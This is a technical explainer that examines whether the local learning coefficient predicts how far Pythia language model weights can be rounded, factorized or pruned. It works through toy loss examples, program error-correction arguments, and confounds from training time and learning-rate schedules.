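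Urdshals and colleagues link the LLC to rounding by comparing two volumes. Suppose the allowed values of each weight lie on a grid with spacing h. Rounding can move the trained weights w* anywhere within a small cell around them, whose volume is proportional to h^d for a network with d weights. If the whole cell lies inside the low-loss region, rounding can't raise the loss by more than ε. Urdshals and colleagues substitute a condition that is easier to work with, which is that the cell's volume must not exceed V(ε), the volume of the low-loss region. With a multiplicity of 1, and leaving out constant factors, the coarsest grid that meets this condition has h^d = ε^λ. The number of levels per weight is proportional to 1/h, so the number of bits per weight is

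b = (λ/d)·log₂(1/ε).

Halving λ would therefore halve the bits per weight. But the formula gives absurdly small values for the Pythia models. With λ = 300, 31 million weights and a tolerance of 0.5, it gives 0.00001 bits per weight, or 300 bits for the whole network. Doubling λ would multiply the number of levels by 1.000007, which is too little to add even one level. The true λ may be much larger than the estimate, and the missing constants may be larger still. At best, the formula predicts whether compressibility rises or falls.

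### A small cell can still stick out

The substitution is the weak step, because having a smaller volume than the low-loss region is necessary for a cell to fit inside it but not sufficient. A shelf can have a larger area than a dinner plate and still be too narrow to hold it.

For example, suppose the two weights in the slanted valley, (w1 − √2·w2)², each range from −1 to 1, and ε is 2^(−10), or about 0.001. The LLC is 1/2, so the formula gives 2.5 bits per weight, or about 6 levels.

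Now round a point on the valley floor, and let e1 and e2 be the rounding errors. The loss becomes (e1 − √2·e2)². If the errors are independent and spread evenly between −h/2 and h/2, each has variance h²/12, and the average loss is

h²/12 + 2·h²/12 = h²/4.

Setting this equal to ε gives h = 1/16. Each weight therefore needs about 32 levels, or 5 bits, which is twice the 2.5 bits that the formula gives. At 2.5 bits per weight, rounding would raise the loss by an average of 1/32, or 32 times the tolerance. Keeping the loss increase within the tolerance for every possible rounding would take about 77 levels, or 6.3 bits.

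The low-loss region here is a strip 2.4 long and 0.036 wide. A square cell of the same area has sides of 0.30, about eight times the strip's width, so most of the cell lies outside the strip.

The gap widens as the tolerance ε shrinks. Dividing ε by four halves the grid spacing h, which adds one bit per weight, so each halving of ε adds half a bit per weight. For a network with a million weights, that is 500,000 bits, the same as for a regular model. With λ = 100, the formula adds only 100 bits to the whole description. The variational code with independent Gaussians has the same problem as the uniform grid.

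### Rounding error depends on curvature

The calculation extends to any network if the rounding errors are small enough for a quadratic approximation to the loss. With independent, evenly spread errors, the effect of the slope averages to zero, and so do the interactions between different weights. Only the second derivative for each individual weight remains. These derivatives add up to the trace of the Hessian, and

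expected loss increase = h²·(Hessian trace)/24.

For the slanted valley, the second derivatives are 2 and 4, so the trace is 6 and the formula again gives h²/4. The formula contains curvature but not λ. For a fixed range of weights, the number of levels grows as the square root of trace/ε.

The toy losses show how far the two predictions can differ. All figures use ε = 2^(−10), weights from −1 to 1, and the same grid for every weight.

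| Loss | λ | Hessian trace | Bits per weight from volume | Bits per weight from average rounding loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1² + w2² | 1 | 4 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| w1², w2 free | 1/2 | 2 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| (w1 − √2·w2)² | 1/2 | 6 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 10,000·w1², w2 free | 1/2 | 20,000 | 2.5 | 10.9 |
| w⁴ (one weight) | 1/4 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.9 |

The very narrow valley has half the LLC of the round bowl but needs 71 times as many levels. When we compared the volumes of their low-loss regions, the order reversed once the tolerance ε was small enough. With rounding, the valley needs more levels at every ε, because the number of levels grows at the same rate for both as ε shrinks.

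The volume argument does work for w⁴, because with only one weight the cell and the low-loss region are both intervals centred on the minimum, so the shorter one always fits inside the longer. The quadratic approximation fails there, but the average rounding loss can be calculated directly and is h⁴/80, so the number of bits grows as ¼·log₂(1/ε), as the LLC predicts.

How coarsely weights can be rounded also depends on how the network scales them. The loss (w1·w2 − 1)² has an LLC of 1/2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), but the trace of its Hessian is 4 at the first point and about 200 at the second. The second point therefore needs a rounding grid about seven times as fine for the same increase in loss. A smooth change of coordinates preserves the LLC but can change the trace, and with it how coarsely the weights can be rounded.

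At the Pythia settings, the estimated LLC can also reduce to a multiple of the trace. If both approximations held and the range of the weights stayed the same, the number of levels would grow as the square root of the estimated LLC, regardless of λ. But the quadratic approximation may fail at a loss tolerance as large as 0.5, so the trace formula doesn't establish what causes the measured results.

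### How a compressor could recover the saving

The volume condition is correct for a procedure that searches for the best point on the grid. If we place the grid at random, the average number of grid points in the low-loss region is V(ε)/h^d, so once the cell's volume h^d falls below V(ε), that average exceeds one. Rounding to the nearest value doesn't search for such a point, and an exhaustive search is impossible for a large network.

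The search is trivial in the slanted valley because the point (0, 0) has zero loss and lies on every grid that includes zero. A compressor that can move along the valley therefore needs only one level per weight. Networks rarely have such a convenient point, but a compressor can use the valley in other ways.

One option is to give weights different precision. When the loss is w1², w2 has no effect on it, so the sender can use 4.2 bits for the first weight and none for the second, which halves the total. In the slanted valley both weights affect the loss, so even the best division, with 26 levels for w1 and 37 for w2, saves less than 0.1 bits in total.

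Rotating the coordinates helps more. The new coordinate that measures position across the valley needs about 45 levels, or 5.5 bits, and the one that measures position along it needs none, for an average of 2.7 bits per weight. This saving requires both the rotation and a different spacing for each coordinate. A rotation leaves the trace of the Hessian unchanged, so with equal spacing the average loss is still h²/4. The receiver also needs the rotation, and a general rotation of a million coordinates has about 500 billion angles, so a practical method would have to use a rotation with a much shorter description.

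Retraining can achieve a similar saving without a rotation. Suppose the compressor fixes w1 at any convenient value, lets training move w2 to w1/√2, and then rounds w2. Only the error in w2 then affects the loss, and 26 levels are enough. The two weights together take 4.7 bits, or 2.35 bits each, slightly less than the volume formula gives.

Urdshals and colleagues use none of these techniques in their main rounding experiments. They clip every weight to the range from −m to m, round it to the nearest of a set of evenly spaced levels, and search for the m that gives the lowest loss. For the same number of levels, a smaller m makes the spacing finer but clips the largest weights. The critical number of levels therefore depends on the spread of the weights as well as on the loss around them.

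### Pruning and factorization

Pruning sets weights to zero, so it can use a flat direction only if that direction lines up with the weights it removes. For w1² with w2 free, removing w2 does not change the loss. In the slanted valley, suppose training has reached the point (0.71, 0.5). Removing either weight alone raises the loss to about 0.5, even though the LLC is the same as for w1². Removing both brings the loss back to zero, but a method that tests one weight at a time would miss this option. Retraining after removing w1 would reach the same result, because w2 would move to zero.

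Pruning a weight also changes it by its full value, which may be far more than rounding would change it. This can move the network out of the small neighbourhood that the LLC describes.

Urdshals and colleagues prune whole attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. They set the weight matrices of randomly chosen heads to zero, then retrain the rest of the network for 1,000 steps at a tenth of the original learning rate. Retraining lets the remaining heads compensate, but random selection doesn't target heads that the network doesn't need. If 10 of 100 heads were unneeded, a random set of 10 would contain only one of them on average.

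Their factorization method replaces a weight matrix with a product of smaller matrices. It uses the singular value decomposition to split the matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each with a singular value that measures its size, and then drops the smallest pieces. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, each remaining piece takes 2,001 numbers to store, so the method saves space only if it drops more than half of the 1,000 pieces.

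The size of a piece can be a poor guide to its effect on the loss. Suppose a layer multiplies one input by 1 and another by 0.1, and the first input is always zero in the data. The first weight can take any value without changing the loss, which lowers the LLC. But factorization drops the second piece first because 0.1 is smaller than 1, even though only that piece affects the loss. Factorization can use a flat direction only when it coincides with a small singular value.

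### Robust programs and short programs

A low LLC can also come from robustness to errors, which may require a longer program. *Simple versus Short* (Murfet, 2024) makes this point with a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. The machine reads the program one symbol at a time and may misread each one with a small probability. These error probabilities are the model's parameters, and they are all zero at the original program. The LLC reflects how quickly the output deteriorates as errors become more likely.

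Murfet and Troiani (2025) extend the argument in *Programs as Singularities*. They add a little randomness to the outputs, which makes the loss rise roughly as the square of the probability of a wrong output. If misreading one symbol makes the output wrong, a probability w of misreading it gives a loss of about w², and the symbol adds 1/2 to the LLC. If the program can recover from any single error, two errors must occur before the output is wrong, so the loss is about w⁴ and the symbol adds only 1/4.

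Murfet notes that a program can gain this protection by running several times and taking a majority vote. As a simplified example, suppose a program has 1,000 symbols, each with one possible misreading that spoils the output, so its LLC is 500. A second version runs the same code three times and uses 100 extra symbols to take the vote. An error in the original symbols now has to occur in two of the three runs to spoil the output, but one error in the voting code is still enough. The LLC is 1,000/4 + 100/2 = 300, so the second program is 10% longer but has a 40% lower LLC.

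This works because the machine reads the same 1,000 symbols three times. Storing three separate copies would raise the LLC, because 3,000 symbols at 1/4 each would give 750 even if the voting code were immune to errors.

Murfet and Troiani prove that if a program can correct any C errors from a chosen set of k possible errors, its LLC is at most k/(2(C + 1)) in a model where only those errors can occur. The restriction matters because a program has no time to correct an error in its last step. Whether error correction lowers the LLC therefore depends on which errors the model allows.

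They also work through a small program that checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. They run it for two steps on the six strings of one or two letters. Of the 30 possible types of error in its code, 24 can't change the output by themselves. In a model with only those 24, the bound on the LLC falls from 12 to 6. With all 30, the loss curves in only four directions. Besides the 24 flat directions that line up with single code entries, two more come from changes to one entry that compensate for changes to another, as in the slanted valley. (Following those two directions would require a negative error probability, so they lie outside the set of allowed models.)

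The LLC of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Murfet and Troiani describe a machine that uses a built-in lookup table to skip part of the program, so errors in that part have no effect. Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the machine, but changing the machine changes it by at most a constant. No comparable result exists for the LLC.

One reader of *Simple versus Short* objected that Bayesian statistics with typical models is well understood as a preference for short descriptions. Murfet replied that this holds for regular models, which neural networks are not, but accepted that programs with reading errors may not be typical either. The post had also warned against assuming a link between the LLC and description length until someone worked out the theory for singular models. Murfet, Urdshals and colleagues have since provided such a link with their two-part code theorem. However,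 the description length in that theorem measures how precisely the weights must be specified, and a robust program can need less precision while containing more symbols.

It is unknown whether training favours error correction in neural networks. Murfet suggests that backup heads, which are attention heads that take over when another head stops working, may be an example. In a transformer with such a pair, performance might drop only slightly if one head is removed but a lot if both are, so pruning one head would be weak evidence of how far pruning could go.

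*Proof idea* (Bushnaq, 2025) proposed a closer connection with program length. In recurrent networks, which can run programs by feeding their outputs back in as inputs, the LLC would be roughly related to Kolmogorov complexity. Murfet answered that the known relation is an upper bound. Symbols that a program doesn't use create flat directions, so a short program limits how high the LLC can be, but other kinds of degeneracy can make it lower. Bushnaq later wrote that *Proof idea* contained many mistakes and replaced it with *From SLT to AIT*.

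The LLC is undefined for weights of fixed precision, because its definition requires weights that vary continuously. *Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) studies fixed-precision looped networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly. It proves that the smallest weight norm among such networks that output a given string equals the string's Kolmogorov complexity, up to a logarithmic factor. At fixed precision, every norm is equivalent to the number of non-zero weights, up to constants. The length of a program therefore corresponds to the number of weights needed to implement it, whereas the LLC concerns their precision. A network that corrects its own errors might therefore tolerate coarser rounding but need more non-zero weights, which would make it harder to prune.

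## What happened when both were measured on the same language models?

In October 2025, Urdshals and colleagues reported that language model checkpoints with a higher estimated LLC were usually harder to compress. They compressed or disturbed the weights in several ways, and the two measures agreed most closely when they rounded the weights. As of December 2026, theirs appears to be the only direct comparison on language models.

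### Models, checkpoints and rounding

The experiments covered nine Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. All nine were trained on the same text, a collection called the Pile, in the same order. Differences in training data therefore can't explain differences between the models, but similar results from all nine are weaker evidence than similar results from nine unrelated models would be.

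Urdshals and colleagues used checkpoints from training steps 2,000 to 90,000. They first merged the weights of the normalization layers into the layers that follow, which removes some weights without changing the network's output. They then estimated the LLC of each checkpoint, keeping the sampler settings fixed within each model. Each estimate takes about 3.5 hours for the largest model. Rounding takes much less compute because it requires only evaluations of the loss.

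An even number n_q describes the rounding grid. The allowed values run from −m to m in steps of m/(n_q/2 − 1) and always include zero. With n_q = 8 and m = 0.3, for example, the values are −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. (There are seven of them, one fewer than n_q, because zero belongs to both halves of the range.)

The choice of m is a compromise. With m = 0.3, a weight of 0.14 becomes 0.1, which is close, but a weight of 0.9 drops to 0.3. With m = 0.9, the large weight keeps its value, but the steps are now 0.3 wide and the small weight becomes 0. The critical number of levels therefore comes from two searches, one inside the other:

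1. Choose a value of n_q.
2. Round the network with different values of m and keep the one that gives the lowest loss.
3. Subtract the loss of the original network.
4. Repeat for other values of n_q, and report the smallest one at which the loss increase is at most 0.5.

A loss increase of 0.5 nats per token is large. It means that the rounded network assigns the correct next token, on geometric average, only 61% of the probability that the original network did. Urdshals and colleagues chose this tolerance because the loss curves bend at about that point, above which removing a few more levels raises the loss steeply.

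### The results by method

If a higher LLC makes a network less compressible, the critical number of levels and the share of weights that must be kept in factorization should both rise with the estimate λ̂. The amount of random noise the network can tolerate should fall.

| Method | Measure of compressibility | Change as λ̂ rises |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding, best range | Critical number of levels | Rises almost in a straight line over selected checkpoints |
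| Rounding, range set by the largest weight | Critical number of levels | Rises, but less close to a straight line |
| Low-rank factorization | Share of weights kept at the tolerance | Mostly rises, but levels off late in training for Pythia-6.9B |
| Noise in proportion to each weight | Noise strength at the tolerance | Mostly falls |
| Equal noise on every weight | Noise strength at the tolerance | No simple pattern |
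| Pruning attention heads | None calculated | Not compared |

Urdshals and colleagues repeated the comparison for the first five methods at other loss tolerances and found curves of much the same shape, so the general trend doesn't depend on the choice of 0.5 as the tolerance.

### How much does a straight line show?

For rounding with the best range, the linear fits had an R² of at least 0.98, where R² is the share of the variation explained by a straight line. Urdshals and colleagues say the volume formula from the previous section predicts this linear increase. But in that formula, the number of bits per weight grows linearly with λ, so the number of levels, which is 2 to the power of the number of bits, should grow exponentially.

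Over a narrow range, an exponential curve looks almost straight, and so does the square-root curve we would expect if both measurements depended only on average curvature. The table below gives the R² of a straight line fitted to noiseless curves of each kind, with evenly spaced estimates.

| How the levels depend on λ̂ | Change across the checkpoints | R² of a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Exponentially | Levels double | 0.992 |
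| Exponentially | Levels triple | 0.980 |
| As the square root | λ̂ doubles | 0.998 |
| As the square root | λ̂ quadruples | 0.993 |

An R² of 0.98 shows that the two measurements rise together smoothly over the checkpoints in the fit, but it can't confirm the volume formula or rule out the curvature explanation.

The fit also depends on which checkpoints are included. Urdshals and colleagues left some points out of the fits, plotting them as transparent dots, and they don't state a rule for choosing the range. If, for example, the critical number of levels rose by equal steps over seven checkpoints and then stayed the same for three more, while λ̂ rose evenly throughout, a straight line would have an R² of 1 for the first seven checkpoints and 0.91 for all ten. So even an R² of 1 over the chosen range is compatible with a relationship that breaks down later in training. Urdshals and colleagues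 claim only that each model has a range of checkpoints where the relationship is linear.

The slope of the fitted line can't test the formula either. As the previous section explained, the formula predicts almost no change in the number of levels when the estimates are in the hundreds. The experiment can therefore support only the predicted direction.

The other tolerances could test the formula more strictly. If the formula is taken literally, the slope of bits per weight against λ should be proportional to log₂(1/ε). Cutting the tolerance from 0.5 to 0.25 should therefore double the slope, and at a tolerance of 1 the slope should be zero. Urdshals and colleagues report only that the curves look similar at different tolerances, which is good evidence of a stable trend but doesn't test the formula's dependence on ε.

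### Rounding without the best range

In a cruder version of the experiment, Urdshals and colleagues set m to the largest absolute value of any weight. No weight is clipped, but a single large weight can determine the grid spacing for the whole network. With n_q = 102, increasing the largest weight from 1 to 5 widens the steps from 0.02 to 0.1, so every other weight loses precision.

The critical number of levels still increased with λ̂, but the linear fits were worse. Urdshals and colleagues suggest that choosing the best range better reflects the loss near the trained weights. The example supports this, because with the cruder method, changing one unusual weight can change the critical number of levels even if the loss landscape around the other weights stays the same.

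### Factorization

Urdshals and colleagues applied low-rank factorization to all the matrices in selected layers. They excluded the first and last layers, never selected two adjacent layers, and did not factorize the embedding and unembedding matrices, which convert tokens to vectors and back. The critical compression fraction is the number of weights after factorization divided by the number before, measured at the point where the loss has risen by 0.5. It is lower for networks that compress better.

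This fraction is not very informative for the smallest models. In Pythia-14M, about 92% of the weights are in the embedding and unembedding matrices. The method can treat at most two of the six layers, so even deleting all the weights in those two layers would leave the fraction above 0.97. Urdshals and colleagues note that the fraction always stays close to 1 for the smaller models, where the embeddings make up most of the weights.

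In the larger models, the fraction mostly rose with λ̂, as expected. The exception was Pythia-6.9B, the largest model, where the fraction levelled off late in training while λ̂ continued to rise. Urdshals and colleagues point out that the loss curves of these late checkpoints bend where the loss has increased by between 1 and 1.5, well above the tolerance of 0.5. So the tolerance may have been too low to show how the checkpoints differ.

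That explanation is plausible, but using a higher tolerance for this model alone would make it harder to compare with the others. Factorization also drops small pieces of a matrix even when they matter to the loss, and the number of these important pieces could change without a matching change in the LLC.

### Random noise

Urdshals and colleagues added two kinds of random noise to the weights. This measures how precise a network's weights need to be, though it isn't a compression method. Relative noise changes each weight in proportion to its size, so at a strength of σ = 0.1, a weight of 2 typically moves by 0.2 and a weight of 0.01 by 0.001. Absolute noise moves every weight by a typical amount σ, whatever its size.

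As λ̂ rose, the networks mostly tolerated less relative noise. For absolute noise, Urdshals and colleagues describe the relationship as more complicated and suspect that changes in the size of the weights during training affected it. If weights grow without changing how the network behaves, the same absolute noise does less damage.

The result is informative because the LLC estimator also disturbs the weights and measures how much the loss rises. Suppose the estimates reflected only average curvature, as they would for a nearly flat quadratic loss. At the Pythia settings, λ̂ would then be 0.05 times the trace of the Hessian. Absolute noise raises a quadratic loss by σ²/2 times the same trace, so a tolerance of 0.5 would give

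critical σ = 1/√(20·λ̂).

If λ̂ measured only average curvature, the network would tolerate noise of 0.022 at an estimate of 100 and 0.011 at an estimate of 400. A change in the size of the weights couldn't disturb this relationship, because it would affect the curvature in both measurements equally. The measurements don't show a simple pattern, which is evidence that λ̂ isn't just average curvature. Either the loss is far from quadratic at these distances, or the sampler disturbs the weights differently from absolute noise. The second is likely, since the Pythia sampler takes larger steps for weights with small gradients.

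Absolute noise also helps to interpret the rounding results. Rounding errors are similar to noise with a standard deviation of 0.29 times the grid spacing. If few weights lie outside the range, the critical number of levels is therefore roughly

n_q = 2 + 0.58·m/σ,

where σ is the strongest absolute noise that the network tolerates. With σ = 0.05, a range of m = 1 needs about 14 levels and a range of m = 2 needs about 25. A network can thus need more levels because it tolerates less error or because its weights have spread out. Since the tolerable absolute noise had no simple relationship with λ̂ but the number of levels did, the spread of the weights probably contributed to the linear fits. The approximation is rough when there are few levels, because many small weights are then all rounded to zero and their errors are no longer random.

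The methods that agreed best with λ̂ all measure error relative to the size of the weights, and absolute noise is the only method in the comparison that doesn't. Relative noise does this by design. Rounding does it through m, because if every weight doubles, doubling m keeps the same number of levels. With factorization, the number of pieces kept doesn't depend on the overall scale of the matrix.

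### Pruning attention heads

Urdshals and colleagues removed randomly chosen attention heads, retrained the rest of each network, and recorded the lowest training loss during retraining. The curves of this loss against the share of heads remaining were too rugged to give a reliable critical share, so the researchers did not plot one against λ̂. Random selection is a likely cause of the ruggedness, since removing 10 important heads can do more harm than removing 20 unimportant ones. Using the lowest loss could add to the problem, because one easy batch of text might determine it. Averaging over many random selections would smooth the curves, but each selection requires retraining the model.

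The pruning experiment is therefore not evidence for or against a link with the LLC. However, it limits how far the results extend, because all the positive findings come from methods that leave the network's heads and layers in place.

### Which checkpoints are missing?

Urdshals and colleagues left out all checkpoints after step 90,000 because the original training runs appeared unstable. Training lasted 143,000 steps, so the comparison omits the last 37%, including the finished models that people would normally want to compress.

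Some methods are also missing models at step 90,000 itself. The rounding algorithm with the best range failed on that checkpoint for Pythia-14M and Pythia-70M. The other methods compared with λ̂ are missing only the Pythia-14M checkpoint. Urdshals and colleagues left it out because its estimated LLC was very large, which they suspected was due to unstable training. They kept it in the pruning plots, which don't use the estimate.

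These exclusions are reasonable for studying normal training, but an unstable checkpoint could have been a useful test. If λ̂ jumps because the network has become more complex, the network should also become much harder to compress. If compressibility barely changes, the jump is more likely to be an error in the estimate. Excluding a checkpoint because of its unusual estimate removes a case where the two measures might have disagreed. The rounding algorithm also failed at this checkpoint, which might mean that the network was hard to round, but the failure doesn't show how compressible it was.

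### Two conclusions from one correlation

Urdshals and colleagues conclude that the LLC is a principled measure of compressibility, since checkpoints with higher estimates degraded more under several kinds of compression. They also take the rounding results as independent evidence that the sampler captures something meaningful about transformers with up to 6.9 billion weights. The main limitations they name are that the estimates are sensitive to the sampler settings and probably differ from the true values.

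The two conclusions rely on the same correlation but different assumptions. Using λ̂ to learn about compressibility assumes that λ̂ reflects the LLC, while using compressibility to check λ̂ assumes that compressibility reflects the LLC. The experiment can't establish both, because nobody knows the true LLC of any of these models. It does show that the sampler and the rounding procedure respond to some common factor, even though their computations are very different. This counts in favor of the estimates, because a sampler returning only noise would not have produced smooth curves across checkpoints. The common factor could be the LLC, the loss landscape at a coarser scale, or simply the length of training.

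The experiment also treats compressibility as a single number for the whole network. Urdshals and colleagues point out that any measure of lossy compression depends on a dataset, and that the choice of dataset implicitly determines which abilities to preserve. They hope later work will establish the minimum number of bits needed for a particular capability, which would help developers decide how to protect model weights. Average loss on the Pile isn't enough to establish this, because compression could raise it by 0.5 nats per token in two networks and leave only one of them able to write working code.

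### Have others repeated the comparison?

No other group appears to have replicated the experiments, and no review of them appears to have been published. Troiani and Murfet cited the work in September 2026 without listing a journal or conference for it. Murfet co-wrote both papers, so the citation isn't an independent assessment.

The closest related experiment doesn't use language models. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking* (2025) estimates the LLC of low-rank neural networks and fits a quadratic curve to the estimates as a function of rank. A quadratic is theoretically plausible because a 100 by 100 weight matrix of rank r can change in r·(200 − r) independent directions, and in a regular parameterization each would add 1/2 to the coefficient. The coefficient would then be 950 at rank 10, 1,800 at rank 20 and 5,000 at full rank.

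A lower-rank network takes fewer numbers to store, so this experiment compares λ̂ with a form of description length. But it varies the rank of the network itself, whereas Urdshals and colleagues took existing networks and measured how far they could reduce the rank before the loss rose too much. An estimate that increases with a network's rank doesn't necessarily predict how far another network can be factorized without raising the loss too much.

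Researchers have studied compression alone in more models. *Training dynamics impact post-training* (2025) tracks the error from 4-bit rounding during the training of several open language models and links changes in that error to learning rate decay. Urdshals and colleagues left out the part of Pythia's training where the learning rate was lowest, so their results can't show whether λ̂ and the critical number of levels still moved together there.

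## Does the correlation reflect complexity or only training time?

Each curve in the Pythia comparison follows one model through one training run. The estimated LLC, λ̂, rises smoothly with the training step in all but the three smallest models, and the critical number of levels mostly rises too. Urdshals and colleagues also plotted the critical number against the training step, and the curves looked much like the ones against λ̂, as they expected, because λ̂ itself increases with the step. The plots therefore can't show whether a network gets harder to round because it is more complex or because something else changes during training.

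### Two quantities that rise together

Two series with a shared trend easily produce a high R². For example, the logarithm and the square root of the training step don't depend on any property of a network, but a straight line relating them at steps 2,000, 10,000, 20,000 and so on up to 90,000 has an R² of 0.93. The R² rises to 0.97 without the first checkpoint and to 0.99 without the first two. The Pythia fits have an R² of at least 0.98 over selected checkpoints, so a shared trend could account for them.

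The agreement between nine models is weaker evidence for complexity than it seems, because anything that grows during training, such as the electricity used so far, would correlate with the critical number of levels in all nine. The exceptions don't separate complexity from training time either. When factorization of Pythia-6.9B levelled off late in training, both λ̂ and the training step were still rising. For noise, the plots against the step again resemble those against λ̂.

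Comparing the changes between successive checkpoints, a common remedy, wouldn't be enough here. The logarithm and the square root both grow more and more slowly, so their changes shrink together and still correlate. A better control would be to fit a smooth curve to each quantity over time and compare the deviations from those curves. If the correlation reflects complexity, a network whose λ̂ is unusually high for step 40,000 should also need unusually many levels for that step. The three smallest models would be the most useful for this test because their estimates don't rise smoothly, but Urdshals and colleagues report no such test.

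It would be better still to train the same architecture in separate runs with different learning rates or batch sizes, and compare all the networks at the same step. The step couldn't explain any correlation because it would be the same for every network. Lau and colleagues found that changing the learning rate or batch size shifts λ̂ in image networks, so there would probably be enough variation to measure.

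For Pythia, the amount of training predicts the difficulty of rounding well without any help from λ̂. Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, took 20 checkpoints from each of six Pythia models, up to step 98,000. They rounded the weights to 2, 3 or 4 bits with GPTQ, a popular method that adjusts some weights to compensate for rounding errors in others. One formula described the results:

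loss increase = 0.017·D^0.525 / (N^0.226·P^5.50).

D is the number of training tokens, N the number of weights outside the embeddings, and P the number of bits per weight. Doubling the training data makes the increase in loss 44% larger. For a model with a billion weights and a tolerance of 0.5, the formula gives 1.9 bits per weight at step 2,000 and 2.8 at step 90,000, or about 3.8 and 6.7 levels. The LLC comparison covers the same range of steps.

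### Three possible curves

The shape of the relationship could be more informative than its direction, because different explanations predict different curves. Under the volume formula discussed earlier, the number of levels grows exponentially with λ, while curvature alone would make it grow as √λ̂ if the clamping range stayed fixed. The fits by Urdshals and colleagues are linear in the number of levels, which neither argument predicts.

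The table compares the three curves using invented values. All three pass through 20 levels at an estimate of 100 and 40 levels at an estimate of 400.

| λ̂ | Exponential (volume) | Straight line (fitted) | Square root (curvature) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17.8 | 16.7 | 14.1 |
| 100 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 200 | 25.2 | 26.7 | 28.3 |
| 400 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 800 | 100.8 | 66.7 | 56.6 |

Between the two shared points, the curves are never more than about three levels apart. The rounding scheme allows only even values of n_q, so a difference of this size is hard to detect. Outside that range the curves separate quickly, and it would be easy to tell them apart using a checkpoint with an estimate of 800. The simplest test is therefore to include checkpoints with a much wider range of estimates.

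Varying the loss tolerance ε is another test. If curvature determines the result, dividing ε by four halves the grid spacing and roughly doubles the number of levels at every checkpoint. In the volume formula, the same change multiplies the number of levels by 4^(λ/d), which is larger for checkpoints with a higher λ and very close to 1 when λ is much smaller than d. Urdshals and colleagues measured the critical number at three tolerances, so they already have the data for this comparison. Tolerances below 0.5 would test the curvature explanation more fairly, because it relies on a quadratic approximation.

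The clamping range can change between checkpoints, which complicates both tests. In the cruder experiment, where the largest weight sets the range, dividing the number of levels by the size of that weight would roughly remove the effect. Researchers could then compare the result with √λ̂.

### How large should the effect be?

At a tolerance of 0.5, log₂(1/ε) equals 1, so the volume formula gives λ/d bits per weight. Since λ can't exceed d/2 at a minimum of the loss, this is at most half a bit, or 1.4 levels. For λ = 300 and a billion weights, it is 3 × 10⁻⁷ bits. The coarsest grid the rounding scheme can produce has n_q = 4, which Urdshals and colleagues would count as 2 bits per weight, so any critical number they could have measured corresponds to at least four times as many bits as the formula's maximum.

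The formula leaves out constant factors, so it could not predict absolute values correctly. At this tolerance, those constants matter more than the exponent. Without them, the prediction also depends on the unit of loss. A tolerance of 0.5 nats is 0.72 bits, and putting 0.72 into the formula lowers the maximum from 0.5 to 0.24 bits per weight.

Changes during training are also too large for the exponent to explain. The fit by Ouyang and colleagues implies that a model with a billion weights needs 0.84 more bits per weight at step 90,000 than at step 2,000. Even if λ rose from zero to its largest possible value, the volume formula would account for only 0.5 bits per weight. Ouyang and colleagues used a different rounding method, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But if the Pythia checkpoints behave similarly under simple rounding, much of the change must come from the constants, which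 describe features such as the curvature of the loss and the spread of the weights.

One reply is that the estimates are meaningful only up to an unknown scale, which is why Urdshals and colleagues compare only checkpoints of the same model. If the true λ were a million times larger than the estimate, 300 would become 300 million, and the formula would give 0.3 bits per weight instead of 3 × 10⁻⁷. This is a reasonable defence of using λ̂ to rank checkpoints. However, the limit of half a bit still applies, and the slope of the line cannot be tested if the scale is unknown, because any slope would fit some scale.

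The scale may also differ between models, because the sampler's step size and chain length depend on the size of the model. This makes it harder to compare models of different sizes at the same training step, which would avoid the problem of training time. The rough pattern agrees with the theory. Estimates stay in the hundreds while the number of weights grows almost 500-fold, so λ̂/d falls, and Ouyang and colleagues found that larger models lose less performance when their weights are rounded to the same number of bits. But this is only weak support, because the sampler settings differ so much and small and large models differ in many other ways.

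### More data or a lower learning rate?

Researchers who study rounding have proposed explanations for why it gets harder during training. In *Scaling Laws for Precision*, Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) trained models with 30 to 220 million weights on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens and then rounded the weights. Rounding increased the loss by an amount that grew roughly as a power of the number of tokens per weight. Beyond a certain amount of data, further training made the rounded model worse. They suggest that models "compress more information into their weights" as they train on more data, so errors in the weights do more harm. This is close to the complexity explanation of the Pythia result, though they offer it only as an intuition.

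Ouyang and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on how much the weights move. Early in training, weights change a lot between checkpoints, so a network has to work across a range of values. Late in training they hardly change, and rounding can push them outside the narrow range they have recently occupied.

Both studies used models whose learning rate fell as training went on. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping argue in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) that the learning rate schedule, rather than the amount of data, produced most of the effect. To separate the two, they looked at models trained with a warmup–stable–decay schedule, which keeps the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only at the end. In SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion weights trained this way, the rounding error rose quickly at first, stayed roughly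 constant over about ten trillion tokens, and then jumped when the learning rate started to fall.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues then trained their own models with 160 million weights on the same schedule. Once the learning rate had decayed, the rounding error was similar whether they had trained on 10 billion or 100 billion tokens. They also repeated part of the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, who had used a cosine schedule, in which the learning rate falls gradually throughout the run. The error again grew with the amount of data under that schedule. Under warmup–stable–decay, it grew more slowly at 70 million weights and didn't grow at all at 160 million.

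A model trained on ten times as much data has presumably learned more, so these results are hard to explain if rounding gets harder simply because the network stores more information. The learning rate doesn't fully explain them either, because the error also rose slightly while the learning rate was constant. And one cosine run with a higher peak learning rate ended with a lower rounding error and a lower loss than the warmup–stable–decay runs, so the final learning rate doesn't determine the result by itself.

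Pythia's learning rate followed a cosine schedule, falling to a tenth of its peak by step 143,000. At step 90,000, the last checkpoint in the LLC comparison, it was about 38% of the peak. Over nearly the whole range of checkpoints, the amount of data rose while the learning rate fell, so the comparison can't separate either of these from complexity.

The experiments with different learning rates also provide some indirect support for the LLC. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that, at a similar loss, models trained with a higher learning rate were easier to round, and Lau and colleagues had found that higher learning rates lower λ̂. The two studies used different networks, but we would expect both results if a lower LLC made a network more compressible, and a difference in training time can't explain them.

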